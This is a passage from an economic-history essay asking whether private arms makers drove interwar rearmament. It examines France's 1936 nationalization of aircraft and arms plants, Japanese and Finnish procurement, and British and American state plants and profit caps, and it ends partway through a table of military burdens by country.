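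In 1940 officials on the Planning Board, the cabinet's economic planning office, went further and proposed to separate the ownership of firms from their management and shift companies' aim from profit to production. Business leaders fought the plan, and the cabinet watered it down in December. Unlike the Western critics, these officials wanted to weaken the profit motive to increase Japan's production.

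Historians often contrast cautious older groups, such as Mitsui and Mitsubishi, with newer ones that saw an opportunity in Manchuria. The contrast is too simple, because Mitsui had bought half of the Mukden arsenal in 1932. The main example of a newer group is Nissan, whose holding company moved to Manchuria in 1937 and became Manchurian Heavy Industries, half owned by the Manchukuo government. *Manchurian Industry in the 1940s* describes how it replaced the South Manchuria Railway as the leading developer of the region's industry. Nissan arrived six years after the army, so its interest cannot explain the occupation.

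Shipbuilding gives more support to the moderate version of the profit-motive theory. Naval orders helped pull the yards out of the Depression, and in 1935–36 Mitsubishi reported that all its factories were exceptionally busy. The navy used these gains to defend its budget. Navy Minister Ōsumi Mineo told a parliamentary committee in February 1935 that naval expansion had developed private industry, and Miwa warned that cutting the military budget could cause economic devastation. Private profit thus helped the case for more ships, although admirals made that case to the public and parliament.

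The partnership became strained after 1937, as private yards had to put warships first and turn away merchant orders. The tonnage of merchant ships they completed fell by almost half between 1937 and 1941.

### Rivalry between the army and the navy

The army and navy also competed with each other for money, a rivalry that did not depend on private ownership. The army justified its budget requests mainly by citing the Soviet Union, and the navy by citing the United States. In 1936 the cabinet avoided choosing between them by adopting a national policy that called for strength against both countries.

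The navy's share of government spending rose from 15.4 per cent in 1931 to 25.5 per cent in 1936. *An Analysis of Army Ministry Spending in the Manchurian Incident Period* (Hirai, 2017) finds that from 1931 to 1936 the Army Ministry spent over a billion yen on ordinary military costs, 812 million on operations in Manchuria and 454 million on strengthening its forces. *How Was the "Manchurian Incident Budget" Spent?* (Hirai, 2017) finds that the army units' own accounts differ greatly from the Finance Ministry's total, so the record of the Manchurian spending is uncertain.

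The army's and navy's budgets both rose, which could reflect rivalry between them or each service's response to the threat it saw. The orders that reached the factories are clearer evidence of rivalry. The government wanted each machine-tool maker to concentrate on a few models, but the army and navy did not coordinate their demands. By July 1942 one company, Karatsu, had made or tried out 88 types of machine tool, and the next year it asked permission to add 16 more, mostly because the military and its suppliers wanted them.

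## Did France's nationalization of 1936 slow its rearmament?

France was the only great power to change the ownership of much of its arms industry during the arms race. In August 1936 its parliament let the government take over private arms plants by decree. Within a year the state controlled most of the country's airframe makers and the arms workshops of Schneider, France's most famous weapons firm. French aircraft output then fell in 1937. Strikes, a shorter working week, tight budgets and new aircraft types all came at about the same time as nationalization, so the fall does not clearly support Attlee's view that state-owned industries arm more slowly. The aircraft makers had also been far behind schedule under private ownership.

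### The private makers before 1936

Chapman (1990), in *State Capitalism and Working-Class Radicalism in the French Aircraft Industry*, describes the aircraft makers of the early 1930s as gifted inventors who avoided mass production. After the First World War the government had spread small orders among as many firms as it could, so that France would have spare capacity in another war. In the late 1920s at least 23 companies still built airframes. The Air Ministry, founded in 1928, wanted them to merge into a few strong firms and asked them to form groups. They did, but the groups mostly shared out orders among members that kept their own factories and offices. Ministry contracts let a firm add a flat 10 per cent profit to its estimated costs, which gave it as little reason to economize as the German cost-plus contracts did.

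The aircraft makers put a good deal of effort into rent-seeking, which means pursuing gains through politics rather than through better or cheaper products. In 1930 Georges Houard, the conservative editor of the trade journal Les Ailes, complained of "an immoral rush toward the Air Ministry" for orders, subsidies and commissions. But the firms were competing for shares of a budget they could not enlarge, even though they knew the officials socially and sold them most of their output. The Air Ministry's funds shrank between 1933 and 1936, while Germany was rearming, because conservative governments were cutting spending and the army's leaders disliked the idea of an independent air force.

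They were also slow to expand when orders came. In 1933 Pierre Cot, an air minister from the center-left Radical Party, launched Plan I, which called for 1,010 aircraft in two years. By January 1936 the industry had built 588 of the 725 then due, and in March the ministry postponed the 1935 targets to the end of 1936. Design changes caused some of the delay, but an officer at the ministry said the main reason was that the industry "was not equipped to respond to massive orders". Because orders came irregularly, owners had avoided buying machinery that might later stand idle. German steel companies and Japanese toolmakers held back for much the same reason.

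Tank production was also behind schedule. Edouard Daladier, the defense minister, told the Senate's finance committee on 5 August 1936 that weapons production was two or three months late. The Sénat's *Procès-verbaux* (1936), the committee's minutes, record his complaint that manufacturers neglected military work when they had civilian cars to deliver, because they assumed they could always come to terms with the state. He said the artillery program, which the state arsenals were carrying out, was on schedule, while the tank program, which was entirely in private hands, was not.

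Daladier was arguing for his bill, and guns were a more familiar product than tanks. The army also caused much of the delay with tanks. According to Hamiot's *Les chars de combat français de la 2nd GM*, it ordered three prototypes of its heavy B1 tank in 1926, adopted the tank only in 1934, and then ordered 32.

### The law of August 1936

The Popular Front, an alliance of Socialists, Communists and Radicals, won the elections of spring 1936 after promising to nationalize the war industries. Many Socialists also wanted to take over railroads, insurance, mines, electricity and some banks, but the Radicals wanted to stop at arms, and so did the Communist leaders, who feared frightening the middle class. Nationalizing arms was politically easy, since the state had run arsenals for centuries and even some center-right politicians accepted the idea.

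In June 1936 the Auckland Star's *State Control of Arms Industry* (1936) reported that the government was expected to nationalize 12 works completely, including those of Schneider, Hotchkiss, Brandt and Renault. The Chamber of Deputies passed the bill in July by 484 votes to 85, according to the Auckland Star's *State Control* (1936), though Daladier told the senators the vote was 520 to 66. The bill became law on 11 August.

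The bill let the cabinet, on the proposal of the war, navy or air minister, take over all or part of any business that made or sold war material. Owners would receive compensation, which the government planned to pay in its own bonds, as The Spectator's *France and the War Industries* (1936) reported. Joseph Caillaux, who chaired the Senate's finance committee, objected that the finance minister had no right to pay in government bonds. Daladier put the total cost for 1936 and 1937 at up to 1 billion francs. He would not tell the senators which plants he wanted, because speculators would profit from the information.

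Firms that stayed private needed a license, which the government could withdraw, and its permission to accept foreign orders. Decrees of October 1935 already allowed the state to inspect its contractors' books. Daladier wanted to extend this control to every arms maker and to require separate accounts for military work. He proposed to check only the main parts of each weapon, because a machine gun had 130 parts and inspecting them all would take a very large number of officials.

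The Senate accepted the bill but gave ministers only until 31 March 1937 to carry it out and limited their spending. Each ministry then used its powers differently.

| Ministry | State plants before the law | What it took over | How it ran them |
|---|---|---|---|
| War | Arsenals for small arms, guns and ammunition | Nine munitions businesses | As state arsenals |
| Navy | Naval dockyards | Two minor firms | Left private shipbuilding as it was |
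| Air | None that built aircraft | About 80 per cent of airframe making | As companies two-thirds owned by the state |

Sources: Chapman; Sénat

In practice the War Ministry often took workshops and left the rest of the firm alone. Renault lost its tank works at Issy-les-Moulineaux, near Paris, but kept its car factories. Hotchkiss lost its weapons business but went on making cars. According to a press report in Papers Past, the state took the buildings and special machinery that Schneider used for arms at Le Creusot in the spring of 1937. Schneider walled off this section from the rest of its plant, according to EBSCO.

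Fortune and the British Royal Commission had both objected that a state arms monopoly would have to take over much of ordinary industry. France did not attempt a monopoly, but it showed that a government could take over the final stage of arms production without taking a firm's steel or car business.

### An example for peace

Daladier gave different reasons to different audiences. He told the Chamber that nobody should again make huge profits from a war while others made sacrifices, as Time reported. He told the Senate's finance committee that the law would strengthen national defense. A few days later he told the full Senate that France meant to control arms production and added, "let those who want peace show it by following our example", according to the Evening Star's *Manufacture of Arms* (1936). The same item carried French reports that Germany was steadily enlarging its Rhineland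 garrisons.

On 7 September, within a month of the law, the cabinet approved a four-year army rearmament program costing 14 billion francs, more than the general staff had asked for. Germany had just doubled its term of conscription to two years. The program cost at least fourteen times Daladier's highest estimate of the cost of buying out the private owners. Daladier, the minister who had offered nationalization as an example for peace, was also, according to Garraud, the main architect of French rearmament.

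He may have been sincere, since a government can want an arms limitation agreement and still arm while it has none. The plan France had backed at Geneva depended on a disarmament treaty. By 1936 there was no treaty, and France had taken up the part of the plan it could carry out alone.

Daladier's argument about profits was weaker than it sounded. He told the committee that medium tanks had cost more than 600,000 francs each when a single firm made them, and that the price fell to 300,000 once several firms competed. A senator pointed out that the early price would have included the cost of design. Even without that correction, the example shows that competition among private makers can lower prices, and a state monopoly would have ended that competition.

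Labor unrest was another motive for nationalization. In May 1936 aircraft workers occupied their factories and set off the largest strike wave of the Third Republic (1870–1940). Daladier told the Chamber that the strikes had spread in private firms working for defense but not in the state's own arsenals, and that this had strengthened his belief in nationalization. Cot, who returned as air minister that June, hoped that steady orders and uniform management would calm the industry. He also wanted the aircraft makers to merge. Ministers had spent eight years trying to persuade them, and by buying the firms he could merge them himself.

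### The state aircraft companies

The Senate allowed Cot 270 million francs of the 400 million he had wanted. He bought two-thirds of each company rather than all of it, which let him spread the money over more factories and keep successful designers involved, since his ministry had no engineers able to replace them. He grouped the plants into five regional companies and put an experienced manager from private industry in charge of each.

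| State company | Region | First head | His background |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNCAN | North | Henry Potez | Owner of the Potez aircraft firm |
| SNCASO | Southwest | Marcel Bloch | Owner of the Bloch aircraft firm |
| SNCASE | Southeast | Louis Arène | Director at Lioré et Olivier |
| SNCAC | Center | Outhenin-Chalandre | Director of Hanriot |
| SNCAO | West | Marius Olive | Second-in-command at Bréguet |

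Source: Chapman

AeroVFR's *Retour sur les nationalisations des constructeurs aéronautiques en 1936* (2020) recounts that the plan left out Toulouse, although it was the largest center of aircraft making after Paris. A sixth company, for the south, later joined the other five.

The owners did well from nationalization. Potez was to receive 65 million francs for his factories, offices and landing fields. He insisted on immediate payment, so he had his money before the franc lost value in September 1936. Bloch was to receive 27.3 million. The heads of the new companies earned 300,000 francs a year, and the companies could earn a profit of 10 per cent over production costs. Any profit beyond that went into equipment, a fund for moving plants out of Paris, and social programs for employees.

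Nationalization left private profit on aircraft design almost intact. A private builder could keep his design office, develop a prototype at his own risk, and receive about 15 per cent of the value of every aircraft later mass-produced from it, without running a factory. Morane-Saulnier, Amiot and several others chose this arrangement. Potez and Bloch negotiated a special one, under which they leased their design offices to the state companies they ran and collected one percentage on every aircraft built to their designs and another on those that carried their names. Cot later limited the second payment to 1 million francs a year. Some senators thought that the two men had got too much in return for too little control.

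France is therefore a poor test of what happens when a state removes the profit motive from arms-making. A successful designer still earned more when the government ordered more aircraft, and he no longer had to risk money on a factory. If the profit-motive theory is right, a designer on a 15 per cent royalty has as much reason as any private manufacturer to want bigger orders.

Cot could do even less about engines. The shares of Gnôme-et-Rhône, the largest engine maker, were worth 231 million francs, most of his budget. He bought minority stakes in it and in its rival Hispano-Suiza, which gave the state two seats on each board. In April 1937 he nationalized a smaller maker, Lorraine, hoping it would give the two large firms some competition, but it had only a tenth of the market. Chapman thinks this changed little. The state, the airframe makers' new owner, still had to buy most of its engines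 from private companies that resisted moving their plants away from Paris.

### Exports after nationalization

The law did not stop France from selling arms. Daladier told the finance committee that the state's arsenals already exported weapons, and that both they and private firms could continue to do so with permission. Before the law passed, French arms exports had already fallen from more than 200 million francs a year to about 130 or 135 million. Daladier attributed the fall to other governments' efforts to make their own weapons. France had once supplied Yugoslavia and Romania, which were now ordering from the Czech firm Skoda.

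Nationalization could also send arms contracts abroad. When the state took Schneider's arms workshops, the press expected large export contracts to move to Skoda, which Schneider controlled. If they did, Schneider's shareholders would still profit, but the French government would lose its say over who received the weapons.

Cot set up a state office to promote and approve aircraft exports, taking over a service that the manufacturers' association had provided. The state's promotion of arms sales counts against the export version of the profit-motive theory, though it put a minister who answered to parliament in the place of a private arms dealer like Basil Zaharoff.

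### What happened to output

Histories of the air war usually give totals for French military aircraft close to those below. Counts of combat aircraft alone are lower, so the direction of change is more reliable than the totals.

| Year | Military aircraft built (approximate) | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| 1935 | 790 | 66 |
| 1936 | 890 | 74 |
| 1937 | 740 | 62 |
| 1938 | 1,380 | 115 |
| 1939 | 3,160 | 263 |

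Aircraft output fell by about a sixth in 1937, the first full year after the nationalization law. It then nearly doubled in 1938, more than doubled in 1939, and was still growing when Germany invaded in May 1940. The state owned most of the airframe plants throughout the fall and the recovery, so state ownership cannot explain both, and other causes must account for at least part of the fall.

Limited funding was one reason rearmament was slow. Plan II, which Cot drew up after his return, was to give the air force 2,400 modern aircraft by June 1940. Even building all of them from scratch would have required only about 600 or 650 a year, fewer than the factories had built in 1936. This comparison is rough, because the yearly totals include trainers and other aircraft that the plan may not have covered, but it suggests that the industry was not failing to meet a huge demand in 1937. The air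 force received only 18 per cent of the defense budget in 1936, and Chapman finds that financial and military policy held the Air Ministry back until late 1937.

New designs also slowed the factories. Officials had concluded before 1936 that the aircraft in Plan I would be out of date as soon as they left the factory, and Plan II called for faster fighters and more bombers. A factory that changes models must retool and retrain its workers, and it delivers little in the meantime. Soviet weapons purchases also fell in 1935 because of model changes, although the industry's ownership had not changed.

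The effect of the shorter week is harder to judge. It cut working time by a sixth, from 48 hours to 40, and Cot introduced it in aircraft factories three months before the law required it. With the same workers and the same hours for each aircraft, output would also have fallen by a sixth, which matches the drop in 1937. This is probably a coincidence, because the aircraft makers had workers to spare. In August 1936 Daladier told the finance committee that skilled aircraft workers had nothing to do, and that he had arranged for them to form a third shift in the tank factories that were behind schedule. The shorter week may have limited aircraft output later, as new orders came in.

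Nationalization cannot have caused the strikes, since they came before it and hit private firms. Still, the way the government carried out the law prolonged the unrest. Union members had expected a say in the new companies and were angry to see Potez, Bloch and other employers in charge of them. By the autumn of 1936 rising prices had cancelled out most of June's wage gains. Police informants reported agitation in Marseille, Bourges and the Paris suburbs. In early 1938 a ministry inspector found that union shop stewards had practically replaced the foremen at SNCASO, one of the state companies.

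That leaves the disruption from the change of ownership itself. Officials had to draw up inventories of every plant and set up the new companies, and Chapman says this work interrupted production and made workers fear for their jobs. The ministry was also moving work out of Paris, beyond the easy reach of German bombers. By 1938 the provinces had 60 per cent of airframe production, up from 40 per cent in 1935. Moving factories reduces output in the short run, whoever owns them, but private owners had resisted moving for years, so nationalization probably caused some of this loss. No one can say how much, because these changes all happened within about eighteen months.

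### Did nationalization help or hurt?

Critics said from the start that the law would damage the industry. Houard predicted that it would destroy competition, invention and foreign sales, and Caillaux feared that state plants would become sluggish. Even Henri Laudier, a senator who supported the bill, told the committee that the arsenal at Bourges still had no proper check on its costs or methods. In 1942, two years after France's defeat, the Vichy regime, which governed under German occupation, put Blum, Daladier and other leaders on trial at Riom for leaving the country unprepared. The prosecution blamed the nationalizations and the forty-hour week. The regime wanted to discredit the Popular Front and spare the army's commanders, and it suspended the trial that April before the court reached a verdict, so the charges about the factories are worth very little as historical evidence.

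Chapman takes nearly the opposite view. He accepts that the reform was limited, since it left most engines and design work in private hands. But he argues that after years of drift, the ministry could give orders and machinery to the plants that could use them best, without considering whether small firms would survive. In his view, the full benefits appeared only in 1938 and 1939, when the government committed enough money to rearmament. In 1938 Daladier, by then prime minister, set out to raise monthly aircraft output sixfold.

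The timing fits his account better than the critics'. Output quadrupled between 1937 and 1939, which should not have happened if state ownership had crippled the industry. Plan I had also gone wrong under private owners, so the critics cannot use the years before 1936 as evidence that France gave up a better-run industry.

The recovery is weaker evidence that nationalization helped. Daladier's government spent far more on aircraft and, from the autumn of 1938, loosened the forty-hour week, and either change could also have raised output under private owners. Every new airframe needed an engine, so the private engine makers must have expanded too. Private firms with the same money might have done as well as the state companies. Their record with Plan I makes that doubtful, but Plan I was a small program in lean years.

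Either way, reformers had hoped that governments would choose to arm less once nobody stood to profit from arms, and the drop in 1937 was not such a choice. The French government chose to arm more within a month of passing the law, and for a time its factories could not keep up. Aircraft delays caused by a stocktaking or a change of model weaken a country without making it less willing to fight, and they do little to reassure its neighbors, who can also see the orders. Nor did other countries follow the French example. By the end of 1936 the British Royal Commission had rejected a state monopoly, and Germany was selling off its shares in the United Steelworks.

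## How did countries that relied on private makers arm?

Britain, the home of Vickers-Armstrongs, rearmed later than the Soviet Union, which had no private arms makers. The United States and Sweden waited longer still, although Sweden's gun maker Bofors was large by international standards. If private profit drove arms races, countries with strong private arms firms should have armed early and heavily.

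Private arms makers were therefore not enough to start an arms race. Testing Attlee's more modest claim, that they make one worse, requires other evidence, because the United States and Sweden also faced less danger than the Soviet Union did. The most useful evidence is what arms makers asked of their governments and what they got, which Eloranta and Wilson traced in Britain, the United States, Sweden and Finland. They found that firms often won protection from competitors but seldom large orders.

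### Lean years for the arms makers

After the First World War, governments bought few new weapons. Sopwith, a leading British aircraft maker during the war, failed within months of the Armistice. The Admiralty kept some British shipbuilders in business with subsidies and let others fail. Vickers and Armstrong, the country's two largest arms firms, merged in 1927. The United States government let the Lake Torpedo Boat Company, the navy's second-largest supplier of submarines, fail.

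The wartime contractors that prospered in the 1920s did so by moving away from weapons. Du Pont received so few army orders in the early 1920s that it threatened to stop making smokeless powder. Bethlehem Steel, the leading American shipbuilder of the war, now made its money from steel. The four delegations at Geneva had argued that the owner of an arms factory has a standing interest in strained relations between states. But an owner who can sell steel or chemicals instead, as these American firms did, has another way to make money.

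The industry was still large in Britain. Edgerton (2008), in *The British military-industrial complex in history*, estimates that it employed at least 84,000 people before rearmament, about 20,000 of them at Vickers. He also notes that British defense spending between the wars was high by historical standards. A Liberal Party report of 1928 put it at 3 per cent of national income, compared with 2 per cent in the late nineteenth century and 3.5 per cent in 1913. Orders were small compared with 1918 or 1938, but the makers were not desperately short of work.

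### What lobbying won

Swedish industry had the clearest success in keeping out foreign competitors. In 1921 the Federation of Swedish Industries persuaded the government to tell its departments to prefer Swedish goods. It got the instruction renewed every year until 1935, but never won the permanent rules it wanted. The preference seems to have cost little. In his doctoral thesis, *The Demand for External Security by Domestic Choices*, Eloranta (2002) calculates from official data that it raised the price of the Swedish army's equipment by about 0.2 per cent in 1927–28 and 0.5 per cent in 1928–29. The less complete figures for the navy show increases of 7.9 per cent and 0.7 per cent.

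Swedish firms also kept their factories. The Social Democrats, who led most governments from 1932, wanted to nationalize arms production but gave up because they needed other parties' support and because the country would depend on companies such as Bofors in a war. State arms production stayed at about a tenth of private production throughout the 1930s. When the League of Nations considered a ban on private arms-making, the Federation called such limits on private business "alien" to Sweden.

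The same firms could not prevent cuts to the defense budget. In 1925 parliament adopted a plan that shortened conscription and cut spending on all the armed forces, and it did not raise spending substantially until 1936. Sweden thus reduced its armed forces while almost all its arms industry was private, which the profit-motive theory would not predict. Rising exports until the mid-1930s may have made the cuts easier for the makers to bear.

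According to Eloranta, one reason business did not fight harder for military spending was that national federations of industries represented many firms that made no weapons but still paid taxes. The federations therefore had reason to want a larger share of the military budget for their members, but not a larger budget.

American trade associations also succeeded mainly in limiting state production. Aircraft makers stopped the Naval Aircraft Factory, a state plant, from becoming a large producer of finished aircraft. Car makers helped stop the army from assembling its own trucks from bought parts. But many aircraft makers shunned their association, and they competed so hard with each other that they earned little on military work.

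In Britain, civil servants and officers ran the committees that planned military purchases. One of these, the Contracts Coordinating Committee, disagreed several times with the Federation of British Industries. Its minutes for 1925 to 1927 also record disputes over "rings", groups of suppliers that acted together as a monopoly. So British makers were well organized, though they had no seats on the committee.

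### State plants beside private firms

Britain and the United States relied on private makers less than their reputations suggest. According to Eloranta and Wilson, the state-owned Royal Ordnance Factories met most of the British army's demand for weapons between the wars. The largest, at Woolwich in London, employed about 7,000 people, more than any other arms maker except Vickers-Armstrongs. Private yards built most new British warships, but the state-owned Royal Dockyards launched 19 cruisers between 1920 and 1940.

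Noel-Baker gave a different impression in the Commons on 30 November 1936. According to Hansard, he said that the government was buying about £80 million worth of munitions that year, mostly from private firms. He was asking a hostile question and gave no source, but both accounts can be true. The air force bought its aircraft from private firms, and warships and aircraft cost far more than rifles and shells.

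In the United States, the army's Springfield Armory had a near-monopoly on making rifles in peacetime. The army also made smokeless powder at its Picatinny Arsenal and placed small orders with Du Pont and others only to preserve some private capacity. In the early 1920s the navy turned its yard at Portsmouth, New Hampshire, into a rival of Electric Boat, the leading private submarine builder. Portsmouth then built all four of the submarines the navy bought between 1925 and 1931.

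The Vinson-Trammell Act of 1934, which began the expansion of the American navy, required Navy Yards to build half of the new warships. Navy Yards and private yards split the ships that the United States began during the 1930s almost evenly.

| Type of ship | Begun in the 1930s | Built in private yards | Built in Navy Yards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroyers | 90 | 45 | 45 |
| Cruisers | 21 | 12 | 9 |
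| Submarines | 37 | 21 | 16 |

Source: Eloranta and Wilson

State plants limited private makers mainly by taking orders that might otherwise have gone to them. The Royal Commission wanted the plants to serve as a check on prices, but they were less useful for that. *Government and Industry*, a chapter of the British official history of war production, says that Woolwich had a peacetime reputation for high quality at very high cost. After the First World War it built a batch of locomotives that were slightly better finished than commercial ones but much more expensive. Woolwich did a great deal of development work and employed an unusual number of skilled workers, so its costs were a poor guide to what a private firm ought to charge.

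The chapter also suggests that public hostility to private arms-making may have led the War Office to plan a larger role for its own factories. If so, the campaigners had some success, even though the government rejected a state monopoly. Edgerton remarks that supporters of nationalization rarely paid enough attention to the state plants that already existed.

### Caps on profit

The Vinson-Trammell Act also limited a contractor's profit on warships and aircraft to 10 per cent of the contract price. British officials were stricter. In 1939 the Air Ministry proposed a maximum of 5 per cent, which the aircraft makers said was far too low. By 1936 the Treasury was also insisting that officials compare profits with a firm's invested capital instead of its sales.

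Whether a cap limits profit on sales or on capital makes a large difference. Suppose a firm sells £1 million of aircraft a year and has invested £400,000 of its own money. A profit of 10 per cent on sales is £100,000, which is a return of 25 per cent on its capital. If the state pays for half of the plant, the firm needs only £200,000 of its own, and the same profit becomes a return of 50 per cent. An American firm could therefore obey the cap on sales profit and still earn a high return on its capital. Eloranta and Wilson think the American focus on sales generally allowed higher profits than the British rule did.

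Neither kind of cap removed the motive that worried the critics. A cap on the rate of profit stops a shipbuilder from overcharging for a destroyer, but the firm still earns twice as much from two destroyers as from one. It therefore still gains from a larger navy, though less than it would without the cap.

### Shadow factories and the aircraft makers

The engine and airframe shadow factories that car makers ran for the British state were government-owned, contractor-operated plants. In the summer of 1936 a Treasury committee concluded that it was usually simpler for the state to own an entirely new factory than to subsidize a private owner. The Air Ministry also wanted to attract car makers, who did not want to be left with surplus plant when the orders stopped. From 1937 the War Office used the same arrangement for explosives plants run by the chemical company ICI. German explosives firms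 also worried about surplus plant, and the German army dealt with this in much the same way through the Montan scheme.

In 1940 the Air Ministry criticized the system, telling a government committee that firms running plants for a fee had too little reward for good management and no fear of loss. The committee agreed and recommended using such plants only when unavoidable. But it admitted that some had lower costs than comparable private factories, and it could not name one that did worse than average. The government ignored the advice and had 265 such plants by March 1945.

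The Air Ministry never set up aircraft factories under its own management. It argued that such factories would be slow to start and hard to close, much as opponents of state ownership had argued at Geneva. According to *Government and Industry*, its main reason was that it expected to need private designers in a war and wanted to maintain a large private industry until then. It therefore reserved its orders for a "family" of sixteen aircraft firms and four engine firms. It gave them some design projects solely to keep their staff busy, and kept most newcomers out.

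The British government ordered aircraft design work for the sake of the makers, which is some of the best British evidence for the critics. But the orders were few before 1936, and paying designers to draw aircraft is very different from buying squadrons. The ministry also wanted the firms to survive for its own reasons. Edgerton describes the British aircraft industry as one that the state maintained for military purposes from the start. If he is right, ownership was a poor guide to who controlled the industry, as it was in Germany.

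### Favoritism in Finland

Finland is the strongest counterexample to the view that democracies kept arms makers under control. Almost all members of the board that controlled its military purchases came from industry, and two chairmen of the Federation of Finnish Industries also chaired the board. By the mid-1920s competitive bidding had often become a formality, and the state would pay up to 20 per cent more for Finnish goods than for foreign ones.

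The Federation's members also helped shape the navy. A committee on defense reform had recommended that more than half of the spending on new equipment go to the army. Naval officers, shipyards and naval associations campaigned for ships instead, and from 1926 to 1930 the navy got more than half. V. M. J. Viljanen, the Federation's managing director, sat in parliament and on the board of a naval association. He tried to have the law require Finnish yards to build the ships. In 1926 three shipyards, afraid the orders would go abroad, asked the Federation for help. It pressed the cabinet, and Finnish yards got the work. The Navy Act of 1927 provided 215 million marks, but by one estimate just one of the two coastal defense ships that followed cost about 210 million.

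Eloranta calls this perhaps the most blatant case of collusion between small groups in interwar Finland. Private firms helped push a weapons program well beyond what parliament had agreed to, as Attlee would have expected. But the officers in the ministry were at the center of the campaign, and they would have wanted ships no matter who built them. Parliament had also cut the program from the cabinet's initial proposal of 520 million marks.

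Higher prices can mean fewer weapons, since a fixed budget then buys less, as the Soviet army found. The preference for Finnish goods also slowed rearmament in the late 1930s. Parliament raised the funds for new equipment from 210 million marks a year to 460 million in 1938, but the ministry could not spend the money as fast as it came in, because it had to buy at home whatever Finland could make, and sometimes the factory did not yet exist. Some of the money was still unspent when the Soviet Union attacked in November 1939.

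Eloranta and Wilson count state factories among the things that restrained private arms makers. This is doubtful as a general rule, because Finland built several state factories against the wishes of private industry and still had the worst favoritism of the four countries. In *Rent seeking and collusion in the military allocation decisions* (2009), Eloranta compares Finland with Sweden and Britain and finds rent-seeking in all three. He attributes the more modest gains of Swedish and British firms to more efficient institutions. Officials' independence from industry may have mattered more than state plants.

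### Sales abroad

British makers could also sell abroad. The Communist Party told the Royal Commission that Britain was the world's largest arms exporter, relying on League of Nations figures for 1928 to 1932 that left out warships and military aircraft. Hankey, the Cabinet Secretary, replied that in 1934 Britain had only 11.1 per cent of the trade, well behind France and Czechoslovakia. He left out sales within the Empire and did not mention the earlier years. Edgerton points out that, by the same measure, Britain had been the largest exporter in 1929, 1930 and 1931, with between 19 and 28.1 per cent.

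British arms exports, including warships and aircraft, were worth about £6 million a year in the late 1920s and early 1930s, and about a third of that was aircraft, engines and spare parts. Edgerton thinks Britain was probably the largest exporter of aircraft until the mid-1930s. The critics were therefore right that British firms armed other countries on a large scale. These sales support the export version of the profit-motive theory better than anything the firms did at home. They are less relevant to British rearmament, because by Noel-Baker's figure the government spent more than ten times as much on munitions in 1936 as foreign buyers had spent on British arms each year a few years earlier.

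### When the money came

Most of the evidence that democracies restrained their arms makers comes from years when there was little money to compete for. Eloranta and Wilson acknowledge this and add that high profits are hard to find, "or at least quantify", in the historical record, though such profits may still have existed. All four countries they studied were democracies, so the study cannot show whether state plants and profit caps would have worked as well under a dictatorship. It also examines who gained from military contracts, a narrower question than whether firms stirred up fear of other countries.

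There is some evidence that arms makers had more influence before the First World War. Eloranta (2017) writes that lobbying by business and officials was often fairly successful in influencing military spending, but his source is a study of 1870 to 1913. Many of the critics' examples came from the same period. Edgerton notes that Noel-Baker's book on private arms-making drew much of its material from before the First World War. The critics may have been describing a real problem that had become smaller by the time they campaigned against it.

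Competition for contracts weakened once governments began to spend. American law had long required the armed forces to advertise their contracts and accept the lowest responsible bidder, though the army had used negotiated contracts for aircraft since 1926. From 1938 it also placed more orders without competition, to give firms practice in making weapons. According to figures from the economist Robert Higgs, cited in Harrison's lecture notes *The Cold War* (2019), the War Department negotiated 13 per cent of its orders directly with suppliers between July 1939 and June 1940. Over the next eight months it negotiated 74 per cent, while the value of its orders rose tenfold. Britain moved partly the other way, as its aircraft makers agreed in the late 1930s to work without cost-plus contracts once production was under way.

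Weaker competition could raise the price of the American program, but the government had already decided to arm when it began to negotiate on this scale. Higgs found that in 1940 American firms distrusted the government and hesitated to invest in war plants. To persuade them, the government let them write off new plants against tax within five years, promised to buy some plants from them, and eventually paid for many of the factories.

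## Do the figures show state-owned industries arming more slowly?

The figures do not show state-owned industries arming more slowly. Between 1930 and 1938 the Soviet Union, the only great power without private arms makers, raised its military burden by more than Britain, France, Italy or the United States did, though by less than Germany or Japan. But a ranking of seven countries is weak evidence about the effect of ownership, because the countries also differed in government, war aims and wealth. Comparing each country with its own past is more useful.

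### Seven military burdens

Most of the figures below come from Eloranta's *Pro Bono Publico?* (2017), which gives military spending as a percentage of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year. His table covers 1930, 1935 and 1938, and the 1939 column comes from Harrison's *The economics of World War II* (1998).

Neither source has figures for 1933 or 1937, and the substitutes are weaker evidence. The German figures come from a table in *Populo Spring 2019* (2019), apparently a student journal. The British figure for 1937 comes from History Learning Site (2012), which names no source. The Soviet figure for 1937 is Bergson's, as reported by Davies and Harrison.

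| Country | 1930 | 1933 | 1935 | 1937 | 1938 | 1939 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 2.3 | – | 5.5 | 6.2 | 10.7 | – |
| Germany | 0.9 | 3 | 6.6 | 13 | 14.6 | 23 |
| Japan | 3.0 | – | 5.7 | – | 22.7 | 22 |
| Italy | 3.8 | – | 3.9 | – | 6.4 | 8 |
| France | 4.6 | – | 6.0 | – | 6.8 | – |
| Britain | 2.3 | – | 2.8 | 7 | 6.5 | 15 |
| United States | 0.9 | – | 1.3 | – | 1.5 | 1 |

Military spending as a percentage of national income. Sources: Eloranta; Harrison; *Populo Spring 2019*; History Learning Site; Davies and Harrison

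Small differences between neighboring columns can come from a change of source. For example, British spending did not fall between 1937 and 1938. History Learning Site puts it at 8 per cent in 1938, while Eloranta puts it at 6.5. The *Populo* figures for Germany are also higher than Eloranta's in the years both cover, at 8 per cent against 6.6 in 1935 and 17 against 14.6 in 1938. By his measure, the German burden in 1933 would be nearer 2.5 per cent than 3.

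Harrison's figures for 1939 use different measures of national income for different countries. He uses GDP for Japan and Italy, and gross national product, which adds income from abroad, for Germany and the United States. For Britain he uses net national expenditure, which deducts the wear on buildings and machines. If a country produces 100, spends 15 on its forces and loses 8 to wear, its military spending is 15 per cent of the gross total and 16.3 per cent of the net one. The difference in definition therefore explains only a little of the rise in Britain's figure from 6.5 per cent in 1938 to 15 per cent in 1939, when Britain was at war for four months. It also doesn't easily explain why History Learning Site gives 22 per cent for Britain in 1939.

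Harrison finds that the choice of prices makes little or no difference for Germany and the United States. It matters more for the Soviet Union, whose military burden rises faster in Bergson's series at constant costs than in his series at the prices of the time. Japan's figures for 1938 and 1939 probably include the cost of fighting in China as well as rearmament.

### The ranking

The next table ranks the countries by how much their burden rose between 1930 and 1938, using only Eloranta's figures. It also gives a rough estimate of each country's 1938 spending, which is its burden multiplied by Harrison's estimate of its GDP in 1990 prices. Harrison calls his GDP estimates indicative but not precise.

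| Country | Rise in burden, 1930–38 (percentage points) | 1938 burden as a multiple of 1930 | Spending in 1938 (billion dollars, 1990 prices) | Who owned the arms plants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 19.7 | 7.6 | 38 | Army and navy arsenals beside private firms |
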